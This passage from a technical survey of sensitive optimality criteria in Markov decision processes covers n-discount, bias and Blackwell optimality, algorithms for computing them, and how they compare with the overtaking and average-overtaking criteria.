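Let $j$ be the first order at which the coefficients differ, and let $c$ be the difference between them at that order. Since $1-\gamma$ behaves like $\rho$ when both are small, the expression in Veinott's definition behaves like a constant times $\rho^{\,j-n}$, and that constant is $c$. The expression goes to plus or minus infinity if $j < n$, to $c$ if $j = n$, and to 0 if $j > n$. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail that the condition holds exactly when the coefficients agree up to order $n$ or the first difference favours π*.

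This is a lexicographic comparison of gains, then biases, then $y_1$, and so on up to $y_n$, where each term matters only if all earlier terms are equal. Order −1 is therefore gain optimality, and order 0 is bias optimality.

Raising $n$ by one adds a coefficient to the comparison, so the set of $n$-discount optimal policies shrinks or stays the same. It never becomes empty, because a Blackwell optimal policy is $n$-discount optimal for every $n$. Without Blackwell's theorem, it would not be obvious that an $n$-discount optimal policy exists, since different policies might have the best coefficients from different states.

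Cao and Zhang define their criteria by the lexicographic rule, without mentioning discounting. They take the policies with the highest gain, keep those with the highest bias, and continue with the later coefficients, which they call higher-order biases. They prove, by improving policies step by step, that an optimal policy exists at each stage. The criteria are the same as Veinott's, but they thought the older theory had missed "its deserved popularity" because it was so complicated.

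### The four choices again

In the four-choice example, the coefficients from the start state follow directly from the weights for a single reward:

| Choice | $y_{-1}$ (gain) | $y_0$ (bias) | $y_1$ | Optimal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 0.9 now | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | order −1 only |
| (b) 1 after one step | 0 | 1 | −2 | every order |
| (c) 1 after two steps | 0 | 1 | −3 | orders −1 and 0 |
| (d) nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | order −1 only |

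The first two orders confirm that all four choices are gain optimal and that only (b) and (c) are bias optimal. At order 1, (b) is better than (c) because its reward comes one step earlier. Choice (d) has the highest $y_1$, but it has already been eliminated because it is not bias optimal.

A difference at one order outweighs any difference at a later order, however large. If the reward of 1 in (b) came after a million steps instead of one, a bias-optimal agent would still wait for it rather than take 0.9 at once. A discounting agent would wait only if γ were above about 0.9999999. Bias optimality depends on the size of temporary rewards but not on their delay, which order 1 takes into account only to break ties. For example, if the reward in (a) were exactly 1, (a) would tie with (b) on bias and win at order 1.

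### How many mistakes each order permits

The same expansion applies to single actions. For a stationary policy π, define the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ as the change in discounted value when the agent takes $a$ once and follows π afterwards:

$$A_\rho(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v_\gamma(s') - v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\psi_{-1}}{\rho} + \psi_0 + \rho\,\psi_1 + \cdots$$

Substituting the series for $v_\gamma$ gives the coefficients. For $k \ge 1$,

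$$\psi_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,y_k(s') - y_k(s) - y_{k-1}(s).$$

The formula for $\psi_0$ also has the reward $r(s,a)$ on the right, and the one for $\psi_{-1}$ has no last term.

If π is Blackwell optimal, no action has a positive advantage when ρ is small, so the first non-zero coefficient of any action's advantage is negative. We call an action a mistake of order $k$ if this coefficient is at order $k$. Compared with (b), choices (a) and (d) are mistakes of order 0, with losses of 0.1 and 1. Choice (c) is a mistake of order 1 because $\psi_0 = 0$ and $\psi_1 = -1$.

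Sladký used these coefficients to characterize every n-discount optimal policy, including those that depend on the history. Such a policy makes no mistakes of order $n$ or lower. It can make mistakes of order $n+1$ only if their long-run average loss per step is 0, and mistakes of higher orders do not affect its n-discount optimality.

With $n = -1$, this explains the freedom of the warehouse manager who cares only about average cost. The manager must never take an action that worsens the best achievable average cost, but can keep wasting money forever if the occasions become rare enough. A bias-optimal manager can never waste money, but can keep making mistakes of timing under the same condition.

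For a stationary policy, an average cost of 0 means that mistakes of order $n+1$ happen only in transient states, because a mistake in a recurrent state would recur at a positive rate.

### Why finitely many orders are enough

A Blackwell optimal policy must be $n$-discount optimal for every $n$, but checking finitely many orders is enough. In a model with $N$ states, a policy π with $m$ recurrent classes is Blackwell optimal if it is $(N-m)$-discount optimal.

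To see why, look at the coefficients $\psi_k$ for $k \ge 1$. The equation $y_{k-1} + y_k = Py_k$ turns them into

$$\psi_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a) - p(s'|s,\pi(s))\big]\,y_k(s'),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action that π takes in $s$. The bracket is the same for every $k$, and only the vector $y_k$ changes. Each of these vectors comes from the previous one by multiplication with $-D$, and all of them satisfy $P^*y_k = 0$. Since $P^*$ has rank $m$, they lie in a space of dimension $N-m$. When repeated multiplication by one matrix generates a sequence of vectors in a space of dimension $q$, every vector after the first $q$ is a linear combination of those $q$. So if $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_{N-m}$ are all 0, the later coefficients are 0 too. The advantage of an action is therefore either 0 at every small interest rate or has a non-zero coefficient of order $N-m$ or lower.

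Suppose that π is $(N-m)$-discount optimal but that the first non-zero coefficient of some action is positive. Switching permanently to this action in that one state gives a policy that is better than π from that state by at least the action's advantage, since every return to the state adds a further advantage. The improvement is at least a positive constant times $\rho^k$ for some $k \le N-m$, which contradicts the optimality of π at order $N-m$. Hence no action has a positive advantage when ρ is small, and π satisfies the optimality equation for every γ close enough to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues rely on the same simplification, comparing a policy only with those that differ from it in a single state.

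The literature gives three different orders at which one can stop. Dewanto and Gallagher report that Veinott's 1969 paper used $N$, the number of states. Sladký's proof also gives $N$, because it uses only the fact that at most $N$ vectors with $N$ entries can be linearly independent. Stopping at $N$ is always safe, but a lower order always suffices in an ordinary MDP, since every finite chain has at least one recurrent class. The improvement to $N-m$ comes from the condition $P^*y_k = 0$, and Cao and Zhang trace it to a 1974 chapter by Veinott.

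The larger figure may come from the kind of model Veinott had in mind. According to *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality*, the 1969 papers allowed substochastic transition matrices, whose rows can sum to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance that the process stops. Such a process may have no recurrent class, in which case $N-m$ equals $N$.

The third figure is $N-2$. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, state it for all models, and Allamigeon and colleagues repeat it. It is correct if all transitions are deterministic, but it can fail if some are random. In a two-state counterexample, state 2 is an end state with reward 0. In state 1, the agent can either take a reward of 1 and move to state 2, or take 0.5 and move there with probability 1/2, otherwise staying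 in state 1.

An agent who always takes 0.5 collects two such rewards on average, so both policies have gain 0 and bias 1. Both are therefore optimal at order 0, which is $N - 2$ here. But their discounted values are 1 and $1/(2-\gamma)$, and the first is higher for every γ below 1. The policies differ in $y_1$, which is −1 for the first and −2 for the second, so distinguishing them requires order 1, which is $N-m$.

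For deterministic models, $N-2$ can be exact. Suppose an agent in a four-state model can go straight to an end state with reward 0, or collect the rewards 1, −2, 1 on the way there. The second option has discounted value $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is positive, but its gain, bias and $y_1$ are all 0, so it first beats the direct route at order 2. Longer examples of this kind need rewards that grow quickly. Gaubert and colleagues show that a much lower order is enough when the rewards are integers of modest size.

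These figures are worst cases. In the four-choice example, $N-m$ is 3, but only one policy is left after order 1, so there is no need to check higher orders.

### Different names and numbers

The numbering differs between the original papers. Cao and Zhang call the gain the 0th-order bias, so their order is always one higher than Veinott's, and their cut-off is $N-m+1$.

| Criterion | Veinott's order | Order in Cao and Zhang | Other names |
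|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | −1 | 0 | average optimality, mean-payoff optimality |
| Highest bias among those | 0 | 1 | near optimality, 1-optimality |
| Highest $y_1$ among those | 1 | 2 | |
| Optimal for all γ close to 1 | every order | every order | Blackwell's "optimal", ∞-discount optimality |

Veinott's own terminology changed as well. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Chains* (O'Sullivan and Veinott, 2017) uses the term "n-present-value optimality", and "strong present-value optimality" for Blackwell optimality. Gaubert and colleagues write "d-sensitive" for "n-discount" but keep Veinott's numbering.

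Sladký's paper numbers the discounted criteria from −1 and a parallel family, based on averages of undiscounted totals, from 0. Order 1 in the second family, average overtaking, therefore corresponds to bias optimality.

The coefficients also vary between papers. Allamigeon and colleagues minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which reverses every inequality. They also discount the first reward, which removes the factor $1+\rho$ from the expansion. Authors who keep the first reward undiscounted but multiply the factor out get $y_{-1} + y_0$ as the constant term instead of the bias. The lexicographic ranking is the same, because if two policies have equal gains, their constant terms differ by the difference in their biases.

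## 1969–2025: Algorithms for computing bias-optimal and Blackwell optimal policies

The coefficients $\psi_k(s,a)$ show which actions are mistakes and at what order, and Miller and Veinott's 1969 algorithm uses them to correct a policy. The algorithm is a version of Howard's policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, switches to better actions and repeats. It works at all small interest rates at once, whereas Howard's method works at one discount factor or with the average reward.

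### Policy improvement

Each round starts from a stationary policy π and has three steps:

1. Compute the coefficients $y_{-1}, y_0, y_1, \dots$ of π, up to order $N$ in a model with $N$ states.
2. For every state $s$ and action $a$, compute $\psi_{-1}(s,a), \psi_0(s,a), \dots$ until one of them is not 0. If it is positive, the action is an improvement.
3. In every state that has an improvement, switch to one. If no state has one, stop.

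Only the sign of the first non-zero coefficient matters. An action with $\psi_0 = 0.001$ and $\psi_1 = -1000$ is still an improvement, though only for interest rates below about $10^{-6}$. If a state has several improvements, a natural choice is the one with the lexicographically largest list of coefficients.

For example, suppose a trader holds an item that costs 1 per step to store. The trader can sell it for 2, or accept a prepayment of 3 and refund part of it one step later. The refund costs 1 if the trader pays it directly and 2 if an agent handles it.

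| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (item in stock) | store | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | sell | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | prepayment | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (refund due) | agent | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | direct | −1 | 3 |
| 3 (end) | none | 0 | 3 |

Starting from the worst policy, the algorithm evaluates three policies:

| Policy | $y_{-1}$ | $y_0$ | $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| store, agent | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
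| sell, direct | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| prepayment, direct | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

In the first round, selling and taking the prepayment both have $\psi_{-1} = 1$ in state 1, because both end the storage costs. The next coefficient, $\psi_0$, is $2 + 0 - 0 - (-1) = 3$ for selling and $3 - 2 - 0 - (-1) = 2$ for the prepayment. The prepayment has the lower value at this stage because the current policy would use the agent. In state 2, paying directly has $\psi_{-1} = 0$ and $\psi_0 = 1$. The new policy is therefore to sell and to pay any refund directly.

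In the second round, the prepayment has $\psi_0 = 3 - 1 - 2 = 0$, since both ways of selling now bring in 2 in total. But $\psi_1 = 1 - (-2) - 2 = 1$, because the trader can use the extra money for one step. The algorithm therefore switches to the prepayment. In the third round, every unused action has a negative first coefficient, so the algorithm stops. The discounted value from state 1 is now $3 - \gamma$, which is more than 2 at every discount factor below 1.

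### Why the method works

Let $v$ be the discounted value of the old policy and $v'$ that of the new one, whose transition matrix and rewards are $P'$ and $r'$. Let $A$ be the vector of advantages of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy. Since $v' = r' + \gamma P'v'$,

$$v' - v = (r' + \gamma P'v - v) + \gamma P'(v' - v) = A + \gamma P'(v' - v).$$

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

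$$v' - v = A + \gamma P'A + \gamma^2 P'^2A + \cdots .$$

The new policy thus collects the advantage of a switch every time it visits the state where the switch was made. For small ρ, the entries of $A$ are positive where the policy has changed and 0 elsewhere, and the powers of $P'$ have no negative entries, so the value rises in every state where the policy has changed and does not fall in any other. Allamigeon and colleagues call this identity the performance difference lemma and cite Veinott's 1974 chapter for it. The argument does not need the rows of $P'$ to sum to 1. In 1975, *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality* extended the algorithm to any non-negative matrices with spectral radius at most 1, so their powers do not grow exponentially.

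The algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, because the values keep rising for all small enough ρ. Since there are finitely many stationary policies, it must stop. When it does, no action has a positive advantage for small ρ, so the policy is Blackwell optimal.

A single round of Miller and Veinott's method takes little computation. Each coefficient is the previous one multiplied by $-D$, so the deviation matrix $D$ need only be computed once, in about $N^3$ operations. Each further coefficient then takes about $N^2$ operations, plus $N$ for every action tested. Hordijk and colleagues gave a higher estimate, of the order of $N^7$, because they assumed that the $k$th step solves a system of about $kN$ equations.

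Rounding errors are a bigger problem in practice. The algorithm must test whether a coefficient is exactly 0, and a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ in $\psi_0$ would override any value of $\psi_1$. A reliable program needs exact fractions or a careful rule for what counts as 0. The number of rounds is also hard to bound.

### The nested optimality equations

When the algorithm stops, every action's first non-zero coefficient is negative, unless all its coefficients are 0. Written out order by order, this condition becomes the nested optimality equations:

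$$y_{-1}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,y_{-1}(s'),$$

$$y_{-1}(s) + y_0(s) = \max_{a \in A_0(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,y_0(s') \Big],$$

$$y_{k-1}(s) + y_k(s) = \max_{a \in A_k(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,y_k(s') \quad \text{for } k \ge 1.$$

Here $A(s)$ contains all the actions in state $s$, and $A_0(s)$ contains only those that attain the maximum in the gain equation. Each later set $A_k(s)$ contains the actions that attain the maximum in all the equations before order $k$. The equations are nested because each maximum is taken only over the actions that attain the maximum in every earlier equation.

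The optimal coefficients satisfy all these equations. Conversely, Cao and Zhang prove that if vectors solve the equations up to order $n+1$, then the vectors up to order $n$ are the optimal coefficients. The last vector need not be an optimal coefficient, because the equations may not determine it uniquely. Finding the optimal gain therefore takes two equations, and finding the optimal bias takes three.

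### Bellman optimality and bias optimality

A policy that attains the maxima in the first two equations for some solution is often called Bellman optimal, as in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*. Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman optimal, and every Bellman optimal policy has the highest gain. Neither converse is true. In Lewis and Puterman's example, taking 1 instead of 100 has the highest gain but does not attain the maximum in the second equation.

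For a Bellman optimal policy that is not bias optimal, recall the agent who can do nothing in state 1, or borrow one unit and repay it from state 2. The gain is 0, so the second equation is

$$y_0(1) = \max\{\,y_0(1),\; 1 + y_0(2)\,\}, \qquad y_0(2) = -1 + y_0(1).$$

Its solutions are $(c, c-1)$ for any number $c$. For every $c$, both actions attain the maximum, so doing nothing and always borrowing are both Bellman optimal, but their biases from state 1 are 0 and 1/2, respectively.

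The third equation determines $c$. In state 2 it gives $y_1(2) - y_1(1) = 1 - c$, and in state 1 it then becomes

$$c = \max\{0,\; 1-c\}.$$

The only solution is $c = 1/2$, and only borrowing attains the maximum.

Policy improvement gives the same result. Compared with doing nothing, borrowing once has $\psi_{-1} = \psi_0 = 0$ and $\psi_1 = 1$, a difference in timing worth about $\rho$. But an agent who always borrows gains this advantage every second step. The discounted number of loans is $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $1/(2\rho)$, so the total benefit is about $1/2$ and appears in the bias. An algorithm for order $n$ must therefore also include order $n+1$, because an advantage that recurs forever adds up to a difference one order lower.

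### Difference formulas without discounting

Cao and Zhang reached the same algorithm without discount factors or Laurent series. They start from formulas for the difference between two policies. If the old and new policies have the same gain, and no action of the new policy changes the expected gain, their formula for the bias simplifies to

$$y_0' - y_0 = D'\psi_0 + P'^*\psi_1,$$

where $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ list the coefficients of the new policy's actions, and $D'$ and $P'^*$ are the new policy's deviation and limiting matrices. If no entry of $\psi_0$ is negative, its entries must be 0 in the recurrent states, since otherwise the gain would rise. The first term is then what the new policy gains at order 0 in transient states. The second is its long-run average advantage at order 1. In the borrowing example, $\psi_0$ is 0 and the agent is in state 1 half the time, which gives the difference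 of 1/2 directly.

Cao and Zhang's algorithm has one stage for each coefficient, and each stage uses only the actions that satisfy the optimality equations of earlier orders. It compares these actions by one coefficient and breaks ties with the next. Martin Puterman's textbook has a similar algorithm that splits each stage into two phases and improves one coefficient as far as possible before turning to the next. Cao and Zhang argue that merging the phases generally saves work, but they report no timings. They prove that every stage stops but give no useful bound on the number of rounds.

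### Nested linear programs

Linear programming replaces the rounds of improvement with a standard optimization problem, in which one minimizes or maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. In a unichain model, the optimal gain is the smallest number $g$ for which some vector $h$ satisfies

$$g + h(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

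Suppose that $h$ also solves the second optimality equation. If the equation determines $h$ up to a constant, the optimal bias is $h + c$ for some unknown $c$. Substituting this into the third equation gives

$$c + y_1(s) = \max_{a \in A_1(s)} \Big[ -h(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,y_1(s') \Big].$$

This is another average-reward problem, with $-h(s)$ as the reward and $c$ as the gain. A second linear program can therefore find $c$, a third can find the missing constant in $y_1$, and so on. In the borrowing example, $h = (0,-1)$ gives rewards of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Doing nothing earns an average of 0 and always borrowing earns 1/2, so $c = 1/2$ again.

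In 1970, Eric Denardo used linear programming to find bias-optimal policies. Avrachenkov and Altman extended the approach to the whole hierarchy of $n$-discount criteria in *Sensitive discount optimality via nested linear programs for ergodic Markov decision processes* (1999). Their algorithm uses nested linear programs to find a Blackwell optimal policy, and produces $n$-discount optimal policies along the way. It applies only to completely ergodic models, which are always unichain. In a multichain model, a policy has a separate unknown constant for each of its recurrent classes, and the classes change with the policy.

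O'Sullivan and Veinott removed this restriction in 2017. They split the step from one order to the next into three subproblems that can be written as linear programs. Each maximizes either a long-run reward rate or the total reward collected in transient states. The data for each program include the solution of the one before, so the length of the numbers could grow exponentially. They proved that it stays polynomial in the size of the original data, and the algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time.

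Grand-Clément and Petrik count $3(N+1)$ linear programs in total for a model with $N$ states, or 303 for 100 states. In 2023, they knew of no public implementation.

### Policy iteration on rational functions

Running ordinary policy iteration with a single γ above the Blackwell threshold is simpler, but that γ can be too close to 1 for normal computer arithmetic. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, instead keep γ as a symbol, so the advantage of an action, like the value of a policy, is a rational function of γ.

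To find the sign of such a function just below γ = 1, they divide out every factor of $1-\gamma$ from the numerator and the denominator and set γ to 1 in what remains. In the trader example, the advantage of selling over storing is

$$2 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{3-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without the factor in the denominator, this is $3 - 2\gamma$, which equals 1 at γ = 1, so selling is an improvement. In the second round, the prepayment has an advantage of $3 - \gamma - 2 = 1-\gamma$, and dividing out the factor again leaves 1.

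These are the same numbers as $\psi_{-1}$ and $\psi_1$ in the earlier calculation. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan prove that the number that remains is always the first non-zero coefficient in Miller and Veinott's test. If the two methods use the same rule for choosing switches, they visit the same policies in the same order.

Hordijk and colleagues had already run the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, on rational functions of ρ. Each step took about $AN^3$ operations, where $A$ is the total number of state-action pairs. Howard's car replacement problem would have needed a table of 32,000 polynomials of degree 40, which they thought a mainframe could probably handle. They also mention that Robert Jeroslow had proposed policy improvement with rational functions in 1972, which weakens Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan's claim to have the first direct policy improvement method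 for Blackwell optimality that avoids Laurent series.

Their main advance is in the bounds. A comparison of two rational functions takes about $N^2$ operations, so algorithms for discounted problems carry over with only a polynomial increase in cost. With $K$ actions per state, this gives:

| Algorithm run on rational functions | Models | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best-cycle method of Madani and colleagues | deterministic | order of $N^4K$ operations |
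| Switching only the action with the largest advantage | deterministic | order of $N^7K^3\log^2 N$ operations |
| Random-Facet | all finite | polynomial in $N$ and $K$, times $e^{O(\sqrt{N\log N})}$, on average |
| Howard's rule, switching every state that can improve | all finite | polynomial in $N$ and $K$, times $K^N/N$ |

Random-Facet sets aside a random action that the current policy does not use and solves the smaller problem recursively. If that action would improve the resulting policy, the algorithm switches to it and starts again. The bound grows more slowly than an exponential function of $N$ but faster than any polynomial.

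The implementation is still slow. On a desktop computer, a basic version solved deterministic models with up to 100 states in about three minutes. With random transitions, it needed minutes for 10 to 15 states and sometimes over an hour for 20, because inverting a matrix of polynomials requires a lot of computation. Since Miller and Veinott's coefficients lead to the same switches, a program could avoid the polynomials by computing those coefficients with exact fractions.

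### Polynomial-time algorithms

Policy iteration usually takes few rounds in practice, but the known guarantees are weak. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan proved a subexponential bound for deterministic models whose rewards have a fixed number of digits, in *Howard's Policy Iteration is Subexponential for Deterministic Markov Decision Problems*. The bound holds at every discount factor, so it also applies to the rational-function version, which makes the same switches as the ordinary method when γ is close enough to 1. But *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) rules out a polynomial bound for policy iteration in general, even in deterministic models. The polynomial bound in the table depends on the rule that picks the largest advantage.

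O'Sullivan and Veinott nevertheless showed that a Blackwell optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time for every finite MDP. Allamigeon and colleagues call the existence of such algorithms an open question, but they study games between two players with opposed interests, while an MDP has only one player.

A polynomial-time algorithm is called strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. In 2017, O'Sullivan and Veinott announced a strongly polynomial algorithm for Blackwell optimality in deterministic models, although Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan later presented theirs as the first.

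For models with random transitions, the obstacle was that linear programming had no strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding one among the two big open problems in optimization. An internal OpenAI model solved this problem in November 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. O'Sullivan and Veinott's method solves a polynomial number of linear programs of polynomial size, so using the new algorithm for each makes the whole computation strongly polynomial, with or without random transitions.

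## 1965–1999: Comparison with the overtaking criterion

Every criterion so far relies on discounting, even where the discount factor approaches 1. Growth economists instead compared undiscounted totals. Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much a nation should save, and refused to give later generations less weight than earlier ones. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965 and David Gale in 1967 studied similar problems over an infinite horizon. Jonsson cites all three for the overtaking criterion, which ranks two plans by their cumulative rewards over longer and longer finite periods.

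### Comparing running totals

Let $S_t^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward of policy π from state $s$, up to and including time $t$. A policy π* is overtaking optimal if

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,\big[S_t^{\pi^*}(s) - S_t^{\pi}(s)\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

Under the lower limit, π* can be behind only if the shortfall shrinks to 0, so it cannot fall behind by a fixed amount infinitely often.

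The overtaking criterion works as one would hope in simple cases. In Lewis and Puterman's example, taking 100 instead of 1 gives a constant lead of 99. In the four-choice example, (b) and (c) are overtaking optimal because they reach the highest total.

The overtaking criterion also selects a policy for the agent that can stay for 5 per step, or leave for a single reward of 10 and then 2 per step, even though no policy there is optimal for two different horizons. The criterion compares π* with one fixed alternative policy at a time. A policy that leaves at any given step, such as step 1,000, is briefly ahead of staying forever and then permanently behind, so staying forever is overtaking optimal.

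### A lead that changes hands for ever

The trouble is that an overtaking optimal policy may not exist. Jonsson gives a three-state example, adapted from Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. In state 1, the agent can take 2 and move to state 2, or take $c$ and move to state 3. After that the process alternates between states 2 and 3 whatever the agent does, with a reward of 0 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. The two reward streams are

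$$2, 0, 2, 0, 2, \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad c, 2, 0, 2, 0, \dots$$

For $c = 0.5$, the running totals are:

| Steps completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Taking $c$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Lead of taking 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In general, the lead of taking 2 alternates between $2-c$ and $-c$. If $0 < c < 2$, the first is positive and the second negative, so each choice falls behind the other by a fixed amount at every second step. Choosing at random in state 1 also keeps falling behind each of the pure choices, so no policy is overtaking optimal.

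Discounting has no difficulty here. Taking $c$ amounts to receiving $c$ now and the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … one step late. That stream is worth $2/(1-\gamma^2)$, so the difference in value between taking 2 and taking $c$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma^2} - c = \frac{2}{1+\gamma} - c,$$

which tends to $1 - c$ as γ goes to 1. Bias optimality therefore selects taking 2 if $c < 1$ and taking $c$ if $c > 1$. At $c = 1$ the biases are equal, but the difference in value is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is positive at every discount factor below 1, so only taking 2 is Blackwell optimal.

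### Average overtaking

In 1966, Veinott proposed a less demanding test, which applies the comparison to the running averages of the cumulative rewards. A policy π* is average overtaking optimal if

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[S_t^{\pi^*}(s) - S_t^{\pi}(s)\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } \pi \text{ and } s.$$

In the alternating example, the average of $2-c$ and $-c$ is $1-c$, so the choice changes at $c = 1$, as it does under bias optimality. The average can represent an agent who will be judged at some distant time and does not know whether that time will be odd or even.

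Veinott conjectured that some stationary policy is always average overtaking optimal. Denardo and Miller verified this in 1968 and also found a necessary and sufficient condition for a policy to be optimal in this sense. A year later, Lippman's three-page note *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1969) linked the criterion to discounting by showing that in a finite MDP a policy is average overtaking optimal if and only if it is bias optimal. Given this result, Veinott's conjecture also follows from Blackwell's theorem, since a Blackwell optimal stationary policy is always bias optimal.

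*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), which approximates bias-optimal policies, still treats bias, 0-discount and average overtaking optimality as equivalent.

### From running totals to discounted values

Fix a starting state and two policies, π* and π, and let $\Delta_t = S_t^{\pi^*} - S_t^{\pi}$ be the lead of π* at time $t$. The discounted sum of any bounded rewards is $1-\gamma$ times the discounted sum of their running totals. Subtracting this identity for π from the one for π* gives

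$$v_\gamma^{\pi^*} - v_\gamma^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Delta_t .$$

The difference in value is thus an Abel average of the leads. Overtaking, average overtaking and bias optimality all require the sequence $\Delta_0, \Delta_1, \dots$ to be non-negative in the long run. Overtaking uses the lower limit of the sequence itself, average overtaking uses its Cesàro averages, and bias optimality uses its Abel averages.

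It follows that an overtaking optimal policy is always bias optimal. If π* is overtaking optimal, then for any ε > 0 the lead is at least −ε from some time $M$ onwards. The finitely many terms before $M$ contribute a bounded amount times $1-\gamma$, which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The weights of the remaining terms sum to less than 1, so these terms contribute at least −ε. The lower limit of the difference in value is therefore at least −ε for every ε > 0, so it is at least 0.

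Average overtaking fits in between. If $A_T$ is the average of the first $T$ leads, rearranging the sum gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Delta_t = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}T\gamma^{T-1}A_T,$$

and the weights on the right add up to 1. An Abel average is therefore itself a weighted average of the Cesàro averages, with the weight moving to later and later times as γ rises. The same argument as before shows that every average overtaking optimal policy is bias optimal. None of this needs a finite model, only bounded rewards.

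The converse does not hold in general. The Abel averages of a sequence can have a higher limit inferior than its Cesàro averages, so a policy could pass the Abel test and fail the Cesàro test. The converse does hold for two stationary policies in a finite MDP. As Jonsson explains, the expected rewards of such a policy are a periodic part plus a part that decays exponentially. If the gains are equal, one policy's lead over the other in total expected reward is a periodic part plus a convergent part, and both kinds of average converge to the difference in bias. If the gains differ, the lead of the policy with the higher gain grows without bound.

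Lippman's theorem also covers policies that depend on the history, and here Sladký's account of mistakes is helpful. Let $g$ and $y_0$ be the gain and bias of a Blackwell optimal stationary policy, and take any policy that makes no mistakes of order −1 or 0. Its first $t$ rewards have the expected total

$$t\,g(s) + y_0(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[y_0(s_t)\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. An agent in a low-bias state tends to be ahead for now but worse placed for later. Averaged over time, the shortfall of this policy against the Blackwell optimal one is the long-run average loss from its mistakes of order 1.

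Both criteria therefore require no mistakes of order −1 or 0 and a zero long-run average loss at order 1. They differ only in whether that average is Abel or Cesàro. Since these losses all have the same sign, Hardy and Littlewood's theorem implies that if one average tends to 0, so does the other.

### Summing more than once

Averaging the running totals cannot separate (b) from (c) in the four-choice example. Their totals are 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, …, which differ only in the second term, and that difference vanishes in the long-run average. Summing the totals again gives 0, 1, 2, 3, … for (b) and 0, 0, 1, 2, … for (c), so (b) stays ahead by 1 from the second term on.

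Veinott generalized this into a second hierarchy. Let $w^{(1)}_T$ be the total of the first $T$ rewards, and let $w^{(k+1)}_T = w^{(k)}_1 + \cdots + w^{(k)}_T$ for each further round of summing. A policy is $n$-average optimal if no other policy has a lead over it in $w^{(n+2)}_T/T$ that exceeds some fixed positive amount at arbitrarily large $T$. The case $n = -1$ is average-reward optimality, $n = 0$ is average overtaking optimality, and $n = 1$ is enough to select (b).

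Sladký proved in 1974 that these criteria match the $n$-discount criteria at every order in finite MDPs; Lippman had covered only order 0. *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming* (Hordijk and Sladký, 1975) extended the result to some models with countably many states. One could therefore define the whole hierarchy, including Blackwell optimality in finite models, without a discount factor.

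### Overtaking and Blackwell optimality

Overtaking optimality and Blackwell optimality both imply bias optimality, but neither implies the other. The examples so far include policies that satisfy only the first criterion and policies that satisfy only the second. The table lists the optimal stationary policies from the starting state. Its last row is the borrowing example, in which an agent in state 1 can either do nothing or borrow one unit and repay it at the next step.

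| Model | Overtaking optimal | Bias optimal | Blackwell optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four choices | (b) and (c) | (b) and (c) | (b) |
| Alternating, $0 < c < 1$ | none | taking 2 | taking 2 |
| Alternating, $c = 1$ | none | both | taking 2 |
| Alternating, $1 < c < 2$ | none | taking $c$ | taking $c$ |
| Borrowing | none | always borrow | always borrow |

Choice (c) is overtaking optimal but not Blackwell optimal, because a delay does not change the undiscounted total once the reward has arrived. Taking 2 in the alternating example is Blackwell optimal for $0 < c \le 1$ but not overtaking optimal.

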